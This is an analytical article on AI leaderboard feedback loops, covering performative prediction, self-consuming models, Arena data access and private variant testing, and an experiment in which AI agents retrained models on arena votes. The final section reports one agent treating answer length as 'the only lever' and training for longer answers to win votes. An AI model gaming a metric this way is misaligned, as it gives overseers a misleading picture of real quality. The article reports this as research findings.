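If any one of the conditions does not hold, refitting can fail to converge. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so refitting moves the prediction to 1. That produces an outcome of 0, and the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Leaderboards may have jumps like the one at one half. If most of the attention goes to the model in first place, a one-point change at the top could have a large effect, even if changes elsewhere in the table have little effect.

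A second theorem bounds the distance between stable and optimal predictors:

$$\|\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \le \frac{2 L_z\, \varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

Here $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ is an optimal predictor, $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ is a stable one, and $L_z$ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as the data change. So if predictions have little influence on the data, refitting until the predictor stops changing gives a result close to the best achievable.

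### An illustration: one model's lead

Take an invented model whose answers would earn it a 20-point lead over its nearest rival if nobody published a ranking. Suppose that each published lead adds half its size to the next measured lead, because users and money follow the leader. The first lead is 20 points, the next is 20 + 10 = 30, and the one after that is 20 + 15 = 35. Writing $L_t$ for the lead in round $t$ and $k$ for the strength of the feedback, the rule is

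$$L_{t+1} = 20 + k L_t$$

and for any $k$ between -1 and 1 the lead tends to $20/(1-k)$. A negative $k$ means that publishing a lead shrinks the next one, perhaps because rivals study the leader and copy it.

| Feedback strength $k$ | Lead in successive rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20, 30, 35, 37.5 | tends to 40 |
| -0.5 | 20, 10, 15, 12.5 | tends to 13.3 |
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | grows without limit |
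| -1 | 20, 0, 20, 0 | alternates forever |

The lead settles at a strength of 0.5, where the prediction is self-fulfilling, and at -0.5, where it is self-defeating. Above 1, the lead grows faster every round. The theorem gives the same threshold, because fitting the lead by minimising squared error makes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ equal and reduces the condition to $\varepsilon < 1$, where $\varepsilon$ is the absolute value of $k$.

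These effects are modest when measured in votes. A 20-point lead means winning 52.9% of the time against the rival, and a 40-point lead means winning 55.7%. The order of the models hasn't changed. Feedback would matter more where it could put the wrong model in front, for example if a lucky early result gave a slightly worse model the first boost.

A settled lead also doesn't show how it came about. A 40-point lead could be a natural lead of 20 that feedback has doubled, a natural lead of 40 with no feedback, or a natural lead of 60 that rivals have cut by a third. In all three cases, the next batch of votes exactly matches the published figure.

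To separate these cases, someone has to vary the prediction and see whether the data change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a way to do this for data streams. Their method replaces some of a system's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at intervals, and tests whether the mix of incoming cases changes with it. On simulated data, it raised false alarms in at most 20% of runs and detected feedback more reliably when each pattern stayed in place for longer. An arena could hardly publish arbitrary ranks, and any response from developers would take months. But without such a test, it is hard to tell feedback from changes that would have happened anyway, such as better models and fussier voters.

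### Why a stable ranking can be a poor measure

Stability depends on how a ranking relates to the votes that follow it. The leader in the illustration could have gained its extra 20 points through better reasoning or through formatting that voters like, and its lead would be equally stable either way. The theory does not distinguish the two cases, because the loss measures only how well the ratings fit the votes.

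Optimality doesn't fix this, as a numerical version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Here the coin represents a vote between models A and B, which A would win 70% of the time without any prediction. Each percentage point by which the published forecast exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to A's true chance. The stable forecast is 75%, which is exactly right because 70% plus a fifth of 25 points is 75%. The optimal forecast by squared error is 83.3%, although A then wins only 76.7% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the expected error because it makes the result more lopsided, and lopsided results are easier to predict. A leaderboard operator aiming for performative optimality would therefore have a reason to overstate the leader's strength.

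*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), which presents a newer convergence result, cites earlier examples in which the stable solution has the highest possible performative risk. The bound above rules this out when influence is weak, so these examples are worst cases and not a forecast for leaderboards. But they show that a ranking's stability alone is not evidence that it is good.

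Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that performative prediction is more than a mathematical version of Goodhart's law. If a navigation app names the fastest route and enough drivers take it, the route becomes congested and the prediction fails, though no driver was trying to manipulate anything. The same could happen with a leaderboard if users flocked to the top model and its developer learned from their conversations. Goodhart's law could also apply while the ranking stayed perfectly stable. If every developer trained hard for voters' tastes, the ranking could lose much of its value as a measure of capability.

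### Where leaderboards fit the theory badly

Arena voters aren't told which models they are comparing, so they can't favour the leader unless they recognise its style. Publishing a new table therefore does little to change the next day's votes. Any larger influence has to come through the models that developers build next. In the short run, then, $\varepsilon$ is probably close to zero for an arena, and what matters is how votes change over several generations of models.

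In the basic theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the world reacts to each predictor as if it were the first one anybody had used. But developers keep training on old votes and building on old models, and a leaderboard lead that brought in funding two years ago may still be helping the developer who held it. Extensions of the theory account for this history by treating today's data as a mix of yesterday's data and the response to today's predictor, which slows the approach to a stable point.

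Many developers also respond at once, each training its own predictor of what people like. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier theorem for this situation, which guarantees convergence if the square root of the sum of the developers' squared $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ values is below 1. One developer with a value of 0.5 is well below that limit, but four such developers reach exactly 1 and lose the guarantee. They wouldn't necessarily be unstable, but feedback that looks harmless for each developer separately may not be harmless for all of them together.

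The loop contains two kinds of predictor, the ratings and the reward model, and the reward model is arguably the better example of performative prediction. A developer trains the language model to write whatever the reward model scores highly, so the answers to be judged change at once, and they tend to move towards those that the reward model scores too generously. NVIDIA collects new data after each round of RLHF, which is much the same as the refitting that Perdomo and colleagues analysed. But their theorem doesn't cover reward models, which are neural networks and so don't have a convex loss.

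Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover the ratings either. It requires the loss on each piece of data to be strongly convex in all the parameters at once. A single vote compares only two models, so its loss doesn't change with the ratings of the others and isn't strongly convex.

### Stability with fewer assumptions

Farina and Perdomo's own result removes most of these obstacles. It applies to online algorithms, which repeatedly make a prediction, observe the outcome and update. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor chosen in hindsight. If regret is sublinear, growing more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard methods have sublinear regret, including gradient descent with convex losses.

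The theorem is that picking at random among all the predictors such an algorithm has produced gives a mixture that is performatively stable to within $\mathrm{Regret}_T / T$. This holds however people respond to predictions, even if their response is discontinuous and arbitrarily strong. The same argument works with many players and with data that depend on the whole history. It also covers the logistic loss, which underlies Bradley-Terry ratings, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$.

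The example that alternated between 1 and 0 shows how this is possible. If one refits to all the data so far, not just the latest round, the prediction is the average of a string of ones and zeros, which settles near one half. An arena that fits its ratings to its accumulated votes does something similar. Farina and Perdomo suggest that this is why ordinary learning methods don't produce runaway feedback.

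The guarantee is weak for leaderboards. It covers a table picked at random from an arena's past ones, but an arena publishes its latest. The comparison is with the best fixed predictor in hindsight, and beating that proves little because no fixed set of ratings is likely to do well over years in which the models keep changing. The theorem also assumes bounded losses, which rules out endless growth by assumption. Suppose that the feedback strength in the lead illustration is 1 or more but that no lead can exceed 400 points. The lead then climbs to 400 and stays there. That outcome counts as stable under the theory because the ranking has stopped moving, even though it has locked in a single winner.

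### Retraining on the answers people chose

Performative prediction treats the source of the data as a black box. A separate line of work studies how the data arises when generative models train repeatedly on whichever of their own outputs people preferred. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), the model produces $K$ candidates in each round, a person picks one by the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry rule, and the next model learns to reproduce the picks.

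A small example shows the effect. Half of a model's answers are plain and half are heavily formatted. People see two answers at a time and, when the two differ, choose the formatted one 60% of the time. If $p$ is the share of formatted answers, the next model's share is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p) \times 0.6$$

The share rises from 50% to 55%, then to 60% and 65%. It reaches 89% after ten rounds and tends to 100%, so the model eventually stops writing plain answers, even though people wanted them four times in ten.

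Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that if a model trains only on chosen outputs, the average reward rises to the highest level the original model could reach, and the variation in reward falls to zero. When people choose from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies the probability of an answer $x$ by a factor proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the reward. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as a single run of RLHF with the penalty $\beta$ set to $1/t$. The penalty is supposed to keep a model close to its reference, but if each generation uses the previous one as its reference, the small changes it permits add up, and the restraint on the whole series weakens.

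They also tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second reward favoured images that a classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever they depicted. The shares of the ten classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others. A preference for one quality can therefore unintentionally change the mix of content.

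Reference data, either real data or samples from the original model, limit how far the process goes. In the small example, if two thirds of each round's training data came from the original model, the share of formatted answers would settle at about 52.5%. In the image experiment, the same proportion of real data kept the classes roughly equal while the reward still rose. Real data help less against sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image model from people who deliberately picked the wrong outputs.

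The collapse may depend on everyone having the same taste. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies two groups with conflicting preferences, one of which is picked at random to choose each time. If each group strongly prefers its own kind of answer, the model settles on a mixture in which each kind's share is close to how often its group gets to choose.

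Their proof assumes that people choose from a large number of candidates, but an arena shows only two. Suppose that 60% of voters always want formatted answers and 40% always want plain ones. With two candidates, the arithmetic is the same as in the example above, and plain answers die out. With three candidates, formatted answers settle at 80% of the total, with four at about 68%, and with very many at 60%. Voters who want a plain answer can pick one only if it is among the candidates, and as plain answers become rarer, fewer pairs contain one. Developers generate more than two candidates in training, but if they score them with a single reward model, they have already merged the two groups into one preference.

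Voters' preferences may also follow the models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), people's preferences drift towards whatever the current model tends to produce. When the model trains only on outputs that people choose, almost any kind of output can take over if it starts with a large enough share of both the model's output and users' preferences. In Ferbach and colleagues' version, the most preferred output wins wherever the model starts. With drifting preferences, an early advantage can decide the outcome, and voters will sincerely prefer the winner by the end. If a large enough share of the training data is reference data, the system reaches the same equilibrium wherever it starts.

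All these results concern one model that learns from itself, whereas developers often train on text from other companies' models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models that learn from each other's outputs as well as their own. They extended the definition of a stable point from performative prediction to a pair of models, and enough real data again guarantees convergence. But more human selection, which always raises the long-run reward for a single model, sometimes lowers it when two models learn from each other. A change in the first model's answers alters what the second learns, the second model's answers then become training data for the first, and this indirect effect can outweigh the original gain. A developer could therefore add more human preferences to its training data and end up with a model that people like less.

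## Does a high rank help a model stay on top?

A high rank seems to help a developer a little, mostly by bringing it more data from an arena's visitors. But this hasn't kept anyone on top for long. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 led Arena's main text leaderboard in early September 2026 and was sixth by late November, although its rating had fallen by only three points.

A high rank can help a developer stay on top only through its next models. The leading developer might get more data to train on, test more variants before each release, or attract more money and users.

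### Who gets the data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed account of how Arena's data reaches developers. The researchers combined records of two million battles, as Arena calls its head-to-head comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than its proprietary rivals. They therefore had a stake in the result, though most of the battle records they used were public.

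"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, or 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs. By its estimate, proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

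Much of the gap comes from the number of models each developer enters. If the remaining 119 models were all proprietary, each averaged about 0.52% of the data, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant on the platform to three.

Arena also showed some models far more often than others. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the most frequently shown model from Reka, a small startup. The 34% is probably too high, because it is the largest of many daily estimates, each based on about 64 battles if the sample of 5,800 was spread evenly over its roughly three months. With samples that small, a model with a true rate of 20% could easily appear in more than 30% of the battles sampled on some day. Sampling noise is much less likely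 to explain the tenfold difference between the companies.

Arena's rules let leading models appear more often, so some of this exposure depends directly on rank. In its reply to the study, Arena said it does this to give visitors a better experience, whoever made the models. Under the rules that the study examined, Arena could also retire a model after 3,000 votes if more than three providers offered higher-rated models at the same price or less. The researchers counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing, while its official list of retired models had 47.

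A retired model can't improve its rating if visitors start asking questions that suit it better. The researchers simulated such a shift with four imaginary models and two kinds of task, gradually changing the mix from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the four. Arena's reweighting of votes can correct for some pairs being compared too often, but it can't supply results for a model that never faced the newer questions.

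### What the vote counts show in 2026

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese digest of Arena's tables, gives each model's running total of votes. Subtracting one week's total from the next week's gives roughly the number of new votes each model received. The table covers some of the top 30 models for the week of November 16 to 22, 2026.

| Model | Developer | Rank | Previous total | New total | Change |
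|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1 | 4,273 | 4,262 | -11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2 | 20,779 | 27,193 | +6,414 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 4 | 12,696 | 16,158 | +3,462 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 5 | 15,793 | 18,286 | +2,493 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 6 | 45,469 | 45,315 | -154 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 8 | 84,375 | 84,188 | -187 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 22 | 41,402 | 44,364 | +2,962 |
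| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 26 | 36,936 | 40,248 | +3,312 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 30 | 31,604 | 34,708 | +3,104 |

The model in second place collected about twice as many votes as the three near the bottom, which fits the rule about leading models. Otherwise the link with rank is weak. The model in fifth place gained fewer votes than the one in 30th, and the leader gained none. Small falls in a model's total probably mean that Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing it, and had filtered out some of its old votes. One week is limited evidence, and the totals leave out private tests, but the leader doesn't seem to collect most of the data.

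Models also accumulate votes as they age. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* (2026), a snapshot from March, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 29th but had the most votes, about 103,000.

### How much is the data worth?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much arena data can help a model by fine-tuning three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix, and the rest came from Cohere's own examples of instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. The three runs were otherwise identical, each lasting 1,300 steps of 128 examples.

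They tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% relative gain in the study's summary. By the rating formula, the model went from about 205 points behind Llama to level with it. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't establish a gain of that size in the arena itself. The objection is fair, especially since AI judges can badly overrate models trained on preferences, as happened with Gemma-SimPO on AlpacaEval. Still, so large a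 gain is unlikely to disappear completely with human voters.

The researchers take the slight fall on MMLU as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. This is weak evidence, because MMLU mostly tests what a model learned before fine-tuning, and a model could become much more useful in conversation without scoring any higher on it. A test of conversation with different users would have been more informative.

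The experiment's bigger limitation for judging whether leaders stay ahead is that it compared training on arena data with training on none, while a leader's rivals have some. When arena data made up 30 per cent of the training mix, only about 50,000 examples, it brought nearly three quarters of the improvement. Arena's public releases contain far more prompts than that, so a developer with no privileged access could probably have gotten much of the same benefit.

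Private data has the advantage of being recent. In a sample of about 197,000 single-turn conversations that Cohere received through its own models, 7.3% of December 2024's prompts appeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. If a developer used last month's prompts so well that its model won every vote on 9% of this month's prompts and half the votes on the rest, the model would win 54.5% overall, worth about 31 points. That assumption is extreme, but the gain would be larger than the 26 points that separated first from tenth place in late November 2026.

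Developers can also buy human feedback from labelling companies such as Mercor. Constantin reports that these companies compete with Arena for developers' money, and that Mercor had passed a billion dollars in annualised revenue, about ten times Arena's. A rich developer with a poor rank can therefore get plenty of preference data, but not from the visitors who decide the ranking.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

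A developer can also gain rating points by testing several versions in private and releasing the one that voters like best. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main arena between January and March 2025. Meta tested its variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and had 16 more on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the provider that tested 27 variants then made one model public in second place. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this entry was customised for human preference.

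Choosing the best of several variants raises the published rating in two ways. One of them is pure luck. Suppose that ten variants are equally good. Their measured ratings will still differ, because each comes from a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected size of the largest of $n$ errors, measured in standard errors, is

$$c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

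Here $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single error falls below $x$. The formula averages all values of $x$, weighting each by how likely it is that one error equals $x$ while the other $n-1$ fall below it. With ten equally good variants, the top score is expected to be 1.54 standard errors too high. This excess grows slowly, from 0.56 for two variants to 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

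In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon's score had a margin of error of 10 points after 4,262 votes. If that margin is the usual 95% interval, the standard error was about 5.1 points. A developer that tested ten equally good variants with that many votes each, then published the highest scorer, would gain about 8 points by luck, slightly more than Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over second place. At 1,000 votes each, Arena's minimum, the gain would be about 16 points.

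But the effect of a lucky score shrinks as new votes come in. If Arena pools 4,000 votes from the private test with 4,000 new ones, the expected error halves, and after 36,000 new votes it falls to a tenth of its original size.

The other gain is real, because developers test variants that differ. Let $s$ be the standard error and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. The chosen variant's measured rating is then expected to exceed the average by

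$$c_n \sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

and the real share of that is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$. If $\tau$ is 20 points and $s$ is 10, the best of ten variants appears about 34 points better than average. About 27.5 of those points are real and will survive new votes, while the other 7 are luck. "Real" only means that the variant wins more votes in the arena, which could come from better reasoning or from a chattier tone.

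Cohere's researchers tested both cases in the live arena. They entered the same small vision model twice under different names, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unremarkable, as Arena pointed out. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference, but two pairs of models are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

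### What Arena disputed and what it changed

The main dispute was over the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes its simulation inconsistently. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from twenty. By the formula above, the variants' measured ratings would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

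The two sides largely measured different things. For fifty equal variants with 3,000 votes each, the simple formula gives a gain from luck of about 14 points, so Arena's figure of 11 is a sensible estimate of that error. The researchers' simulation also included real differences between the variants. Arena doesn't deny that these differences exist, and says that helping developers find their best model is good. LMArena had made the same argument for letting developers use the platform's data.

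Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought that Arena's first public replies had missed the point. Arena said that it published only the score of the model that a developer released. Willison answered that this policy was the problem, because it let a company test dozens of variants and publish only the best score, which rewards gaming and hides how good the company's models usually are. His objection holds even if the statistical error is tiny.

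Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The study's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

On fairness, Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. The researchers had found no private models from academic labs. Both can be true if every developer was allowed to submit variants but few small ones knew this or had many to test. LMSYS (2024) had announced preview testing with open-source and commercial developers. But Arena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, so the earlier policy had evidently not made this clear.

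Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on September 18, 2025 it began marking the ratings of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until they had received enough votes after release. It had first planned to do this only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's April 2026 policy explicitly allows all developers to test multiple variants and commits Arena to keeping a public list of retired models. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, and the scores of unreleased ones stay private.

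These changes deal with luck much better than with selection. Readers can see from a preliminary mark that a score may fall, but a developer with 27 different candidates is still more likely than a developer with two to find one that voters love.

Private testing doesn't seem to entrench whoever is in first place, though, because any large developer can do it and several do. A Gemini model took the lead on November 14, 2024, a ChatGPT model replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model took the lead back on November 21. The researchers thought Google was unlikely to have topped the table twice in a week unless it had been testing several variants at once. If Google was doing that, private testing helped to unseat leaders.

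### Money and users

Developers behave as if rank matters. Constantin notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models. Developers also put effort into testing variants and buy Arena's paid evaluations. This suggests they think people outside their companies care about the results.

None of this shows that a higher rank causes more revenue, investment or use. A better model would attract more customers and win more votes even if nobody published a leaderboard, so a correlation between rank and sales is weak evidence that rank drives sales. Arena's own growth shows that developers will pay for feedback, but they might want it to improve their products for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Economists have studied how benchmarks relate to investment more broadly, for example in Chan's (2026) working paper, *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing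 of AI Innovation*.

Near-ties would allow a better test. When two models' ratings differ by less than the margin of error, which one ranks higher is largely luck. In the week of November 16 to 22, Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place with 1513 points (±9) and pushed Meta's Muse Wonder, with 1511 (±6), down to fourth. If, across many such cases, models that narrowly take the higher place go on to gain more customers than models that narrowly miss it, the rank itself is probably responsible. A researcher would need usage data from before and after each change in rank, and would have to exclude cases where a developer had timed a launch or a price cut to coincide with the ranking.

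Votes can also affect which models people use without anyone reading the leaderboard. *Arena owns model feedback loop*, a report by the investment research firm Sacra, describes how Arena uses its votes to train Max, which routes users' requests to different models. If Max favours the models that voters preferred, votes bring those models traffic directly. How much traffic is unclear, and a router can send each kind of request to a different model, which would spread the benefit beyond the overall leader.

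Paid evaluations may also weaken the link between a model's rank and the amount of data its developer gets. A developer that once needed a popular model on the leaderboard to get a lot of feedback can now buy that feedback. This favours rich developers, whether or not their models rank highly.

### Why leaders fall

Reputation is one of the main reasons leaders stay ahead in most consumer markets. In an arena, anonymous voting removes most of that advantage.

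Arena has found one case of something like an incumbent's advantage. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor has chosen a particular model, into battles between two random models. According to the Arena changelog, a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that gave the earlier answers in the chat. Perhaps its answers fitted more naturally with what came before. People presumably choose well-known models more often for direct chats, so popularity could have raised the ratings of their developers' models even with the names hidden.

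When Arena started to count these votes in May, it added a term to the Bradley-Terry calculation for this advantage. In simplified form, the log-odds that A beats B become

$$\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma s$$

where $\theta$ is a model's rating on the logistic scale, $s$ is 1 if only A shares an organisation with the earlier answers, -1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The calculation estimates $\gamma$ from the votes along with the ratings, so the advantage goes into $\gamma$ instead of the popular developer's score. Arena didn't publish the size of the effect in that entry. The correction should work well if the advantage is about the same for every developer, and less well if some developers' styles are more distinctive than others.

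Rivals can also learn from the leader. Every battle sends the same prompt to two models, so when Arena shows the leader more often, it also gives the leader's opponents more prompts. Anyone who can use the leading model can study its answers or train on them. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) argued that Arena should release all its data so that every developer can train on it. He pointed out that a limit on new data would leave the biggest developers with what they had already collected. Even partial releases reduce the value of a leader's private data.

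The main reason is that new models keep arriving. Arena's changelog lists 13 additions to the text leaderboard in September 2026. The ratings of older models hardly move, but their ranks fall as newer ones enter above them.

Claude Fable 5 ranked first in July and early September but had lost the lead by the week of November 9. Elmarhar (2026), in *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King*, reported in July that Anthropic held the top five places, with Fable 5 first. In the week to September 6, Fable 5 still led with 1507 points, and Anthropic held the top three places, according to IT之家. By the week of November 9, Gemini 4 Carbon had entered in first place with 1526 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, IT之家 reported. A week later, Google held the top three places and Fable 5 was sixth with 1504 points.

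Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, fell further. In mid-July it topped the leaderboard for front-end web development and entered the overall top ten, according to IT之家. In early September it was 12th overall with 1489 points. By late November its score had dropped only one point, to 1488, but it was 22nd both overall and for front-end development.

The same thing happens to developers. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) lists new models from OpenAI and xAI in the top ten for text. By late November neither company had a model there. OpenAI had received the largest estimated share of Arena's data in 2024 and early 2025, but that advantage did not keep it in the top ten. OpenAI may have chosen not to train for Arena's voters, or the data may have become stale. If a lead does help sustain itself, the effect is much too weak to make the lead grow every round.

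The turnover has been mostly among large companies. All of the top ten models in late November came from Google, Meta and Anthropic, three of the four providers with the most Arena data in the earlier study. Fully open-source models and those from academic labs ranked far below them. Large companies can afford more computing power, staff, model variants and human feedback, so they would probably dominate even if Arena gave every developer the same data. Arena's rules may widen their advantage over smaller developers, but there was little sign in 2026 that the rules protect one large company from another.

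## What happens when a model is trained on votes and ranked again?

A model usually wins more votes the second time, though not always because it has improved at anything else. Most of the public evidence covers a single round. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from October 2026, provides the fullest record. Ten AI agents trained one model each, and people voted on the models. The agents then had three more days to train their models using those votes, before a second vote. Two commercial cases from April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's GPT-4o, show what can happen when developers tune products to please people.

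### Ten agents and two votes

Each agent was a leading AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, working on its own with internet access and a share of a GPU cluster. All ten were given the same NVIDIA base model, which had about 30 billion parameters and hadn't yet learned to end its answers. Each agent had up to six days and 1,000 GPU-hours to turn it into an assistant, choosing the data and writing the training code without human help.

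People then compared the ten models in a small arena for four days, online and at COLM 2026, an academic conference on language models. As in the public arena, a visitor asked a question and chose between two anonymous answers. On the third day, Huang and colleagues added NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, as a reference. They call it NVIDIA Instruct. They kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes after removing noisy ones, including those from people who hadn't had time to read both answers.

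Each agent next received the records of its own model's battles, between 213 and 276 per model. A record contained the question, both answers and the vote, but not the opponent's name. Nobody told the agents what voters seemed to like. They had 72 hours and about 500 GPU-hours to improve their models, and knew that people would judge the results again. The second arena included the ten retrained models and an unchanged NVIDIA Instruct, and produced 1,319 accepted votes.

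The old and new versions of a model were never compared head to head, so progress is measured by each model's gap to NVIDIA Instruct in the two arenas, using ratings adjusted for answer length and formatting. Eight of the ten models narrowed this gap, and the median gain was 28 points. A gain of that size raises a model's chance of winning a vote against an evenly matched opponent from 50% to 54%.

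The table shows each model's gap before and after the extra training. The unadjusted gaps are the differences between the published ratings, and the lengths are medians, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Agent that trained the model | Use of the battles | Adjusted gap | Unadjusted gap | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | rewrote answers | +1 → +7 | -21 → -93 | 519 → 305 |
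| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | none | -92 → -24 | -199 → -102 | 342 → 460 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | imitated winners | -207 → -35 | -386 → -81 | 61 → 508 |
| Grok 4.7 | preference pairs | -56 → -46 | -139 → -132 | 454 → 401 |
| GLM-5.3 | imitated winners | -70 → -61 | -118 → -133 | 523 → 414 |
| Step 5 Preview | imitated winners | -160 → -62 | -246 → -155 | 326 → 322 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | preference pairs | -113 → -68 | -215 → -167 | 358 → 382 |
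| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | preference pairs | -69 → -83 | -190 → -191 | 335 → 322 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | imitated winners | -156 → -96 | -269 → -214 | 269 → 375 |
| Kimi K3 | preference pairs | -112 → -125 | -220 → -205 | 394 → 468 |

### Longer answers or better ones?

The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first vote. Its answers were very short, and the longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes. For the second round, the agent trained the model on a broad mix of data that included the winning answers from the model's battles, each repeated 60 times, and tuned its system prompt. The median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. On the adjusted ratings, the model's expected share of votes against NVIDIA Instruct rose from 23% to 45%.

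Length accounts for part of this gain, which falls from 305 points to 172 after adjusting for length. But the remaining 172 points could be a real improvement. Someone who asks for an explanation and gets two sentences has good reason to prefer a fuller answer. The model trained by Step 5 Preview also gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

GPT-6 Astra instead searched 170 of its 213 battles for mistakes, wrote 76 corrected answers and trained its model on those, with a penalty for drifting from the earlier version. The model's answers became much shorter. Its median score on the main benchmarks rose from 76% to 87% of the way from the base model's score to NVIDIA Instruct's, the largest improvement of the ten. Its adjusted rating stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct's, but its unadjusted rating fell 72 points further behind.

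The Astra-trained model's unadjusted rating was 365 points above the DeepSeek-trained model's in the first arena and 12 points below it in the second. The DeepSeek-trained model also beat the Astra-trained model 18 to 10 in a short extra round between the leading models, although 28 votes are too few to show much. On benchmarks, the DeepSeek-trained model had closed only about 45% of the gap to NVIDIA Instruct. A developer who looked only at raw votes would have concluded that DeepSeek's approach worked and Astra's backfired.

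One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and versions of its model, even though by its own measurement the reward model agreed with votes about as well as answer length alone did. Agents also used the battles to find and fix faults, including incomplete answers, unnecessary refusals and repetition. Huang and colleagues found no sign that any agent tried to manipulate voters or the arena.

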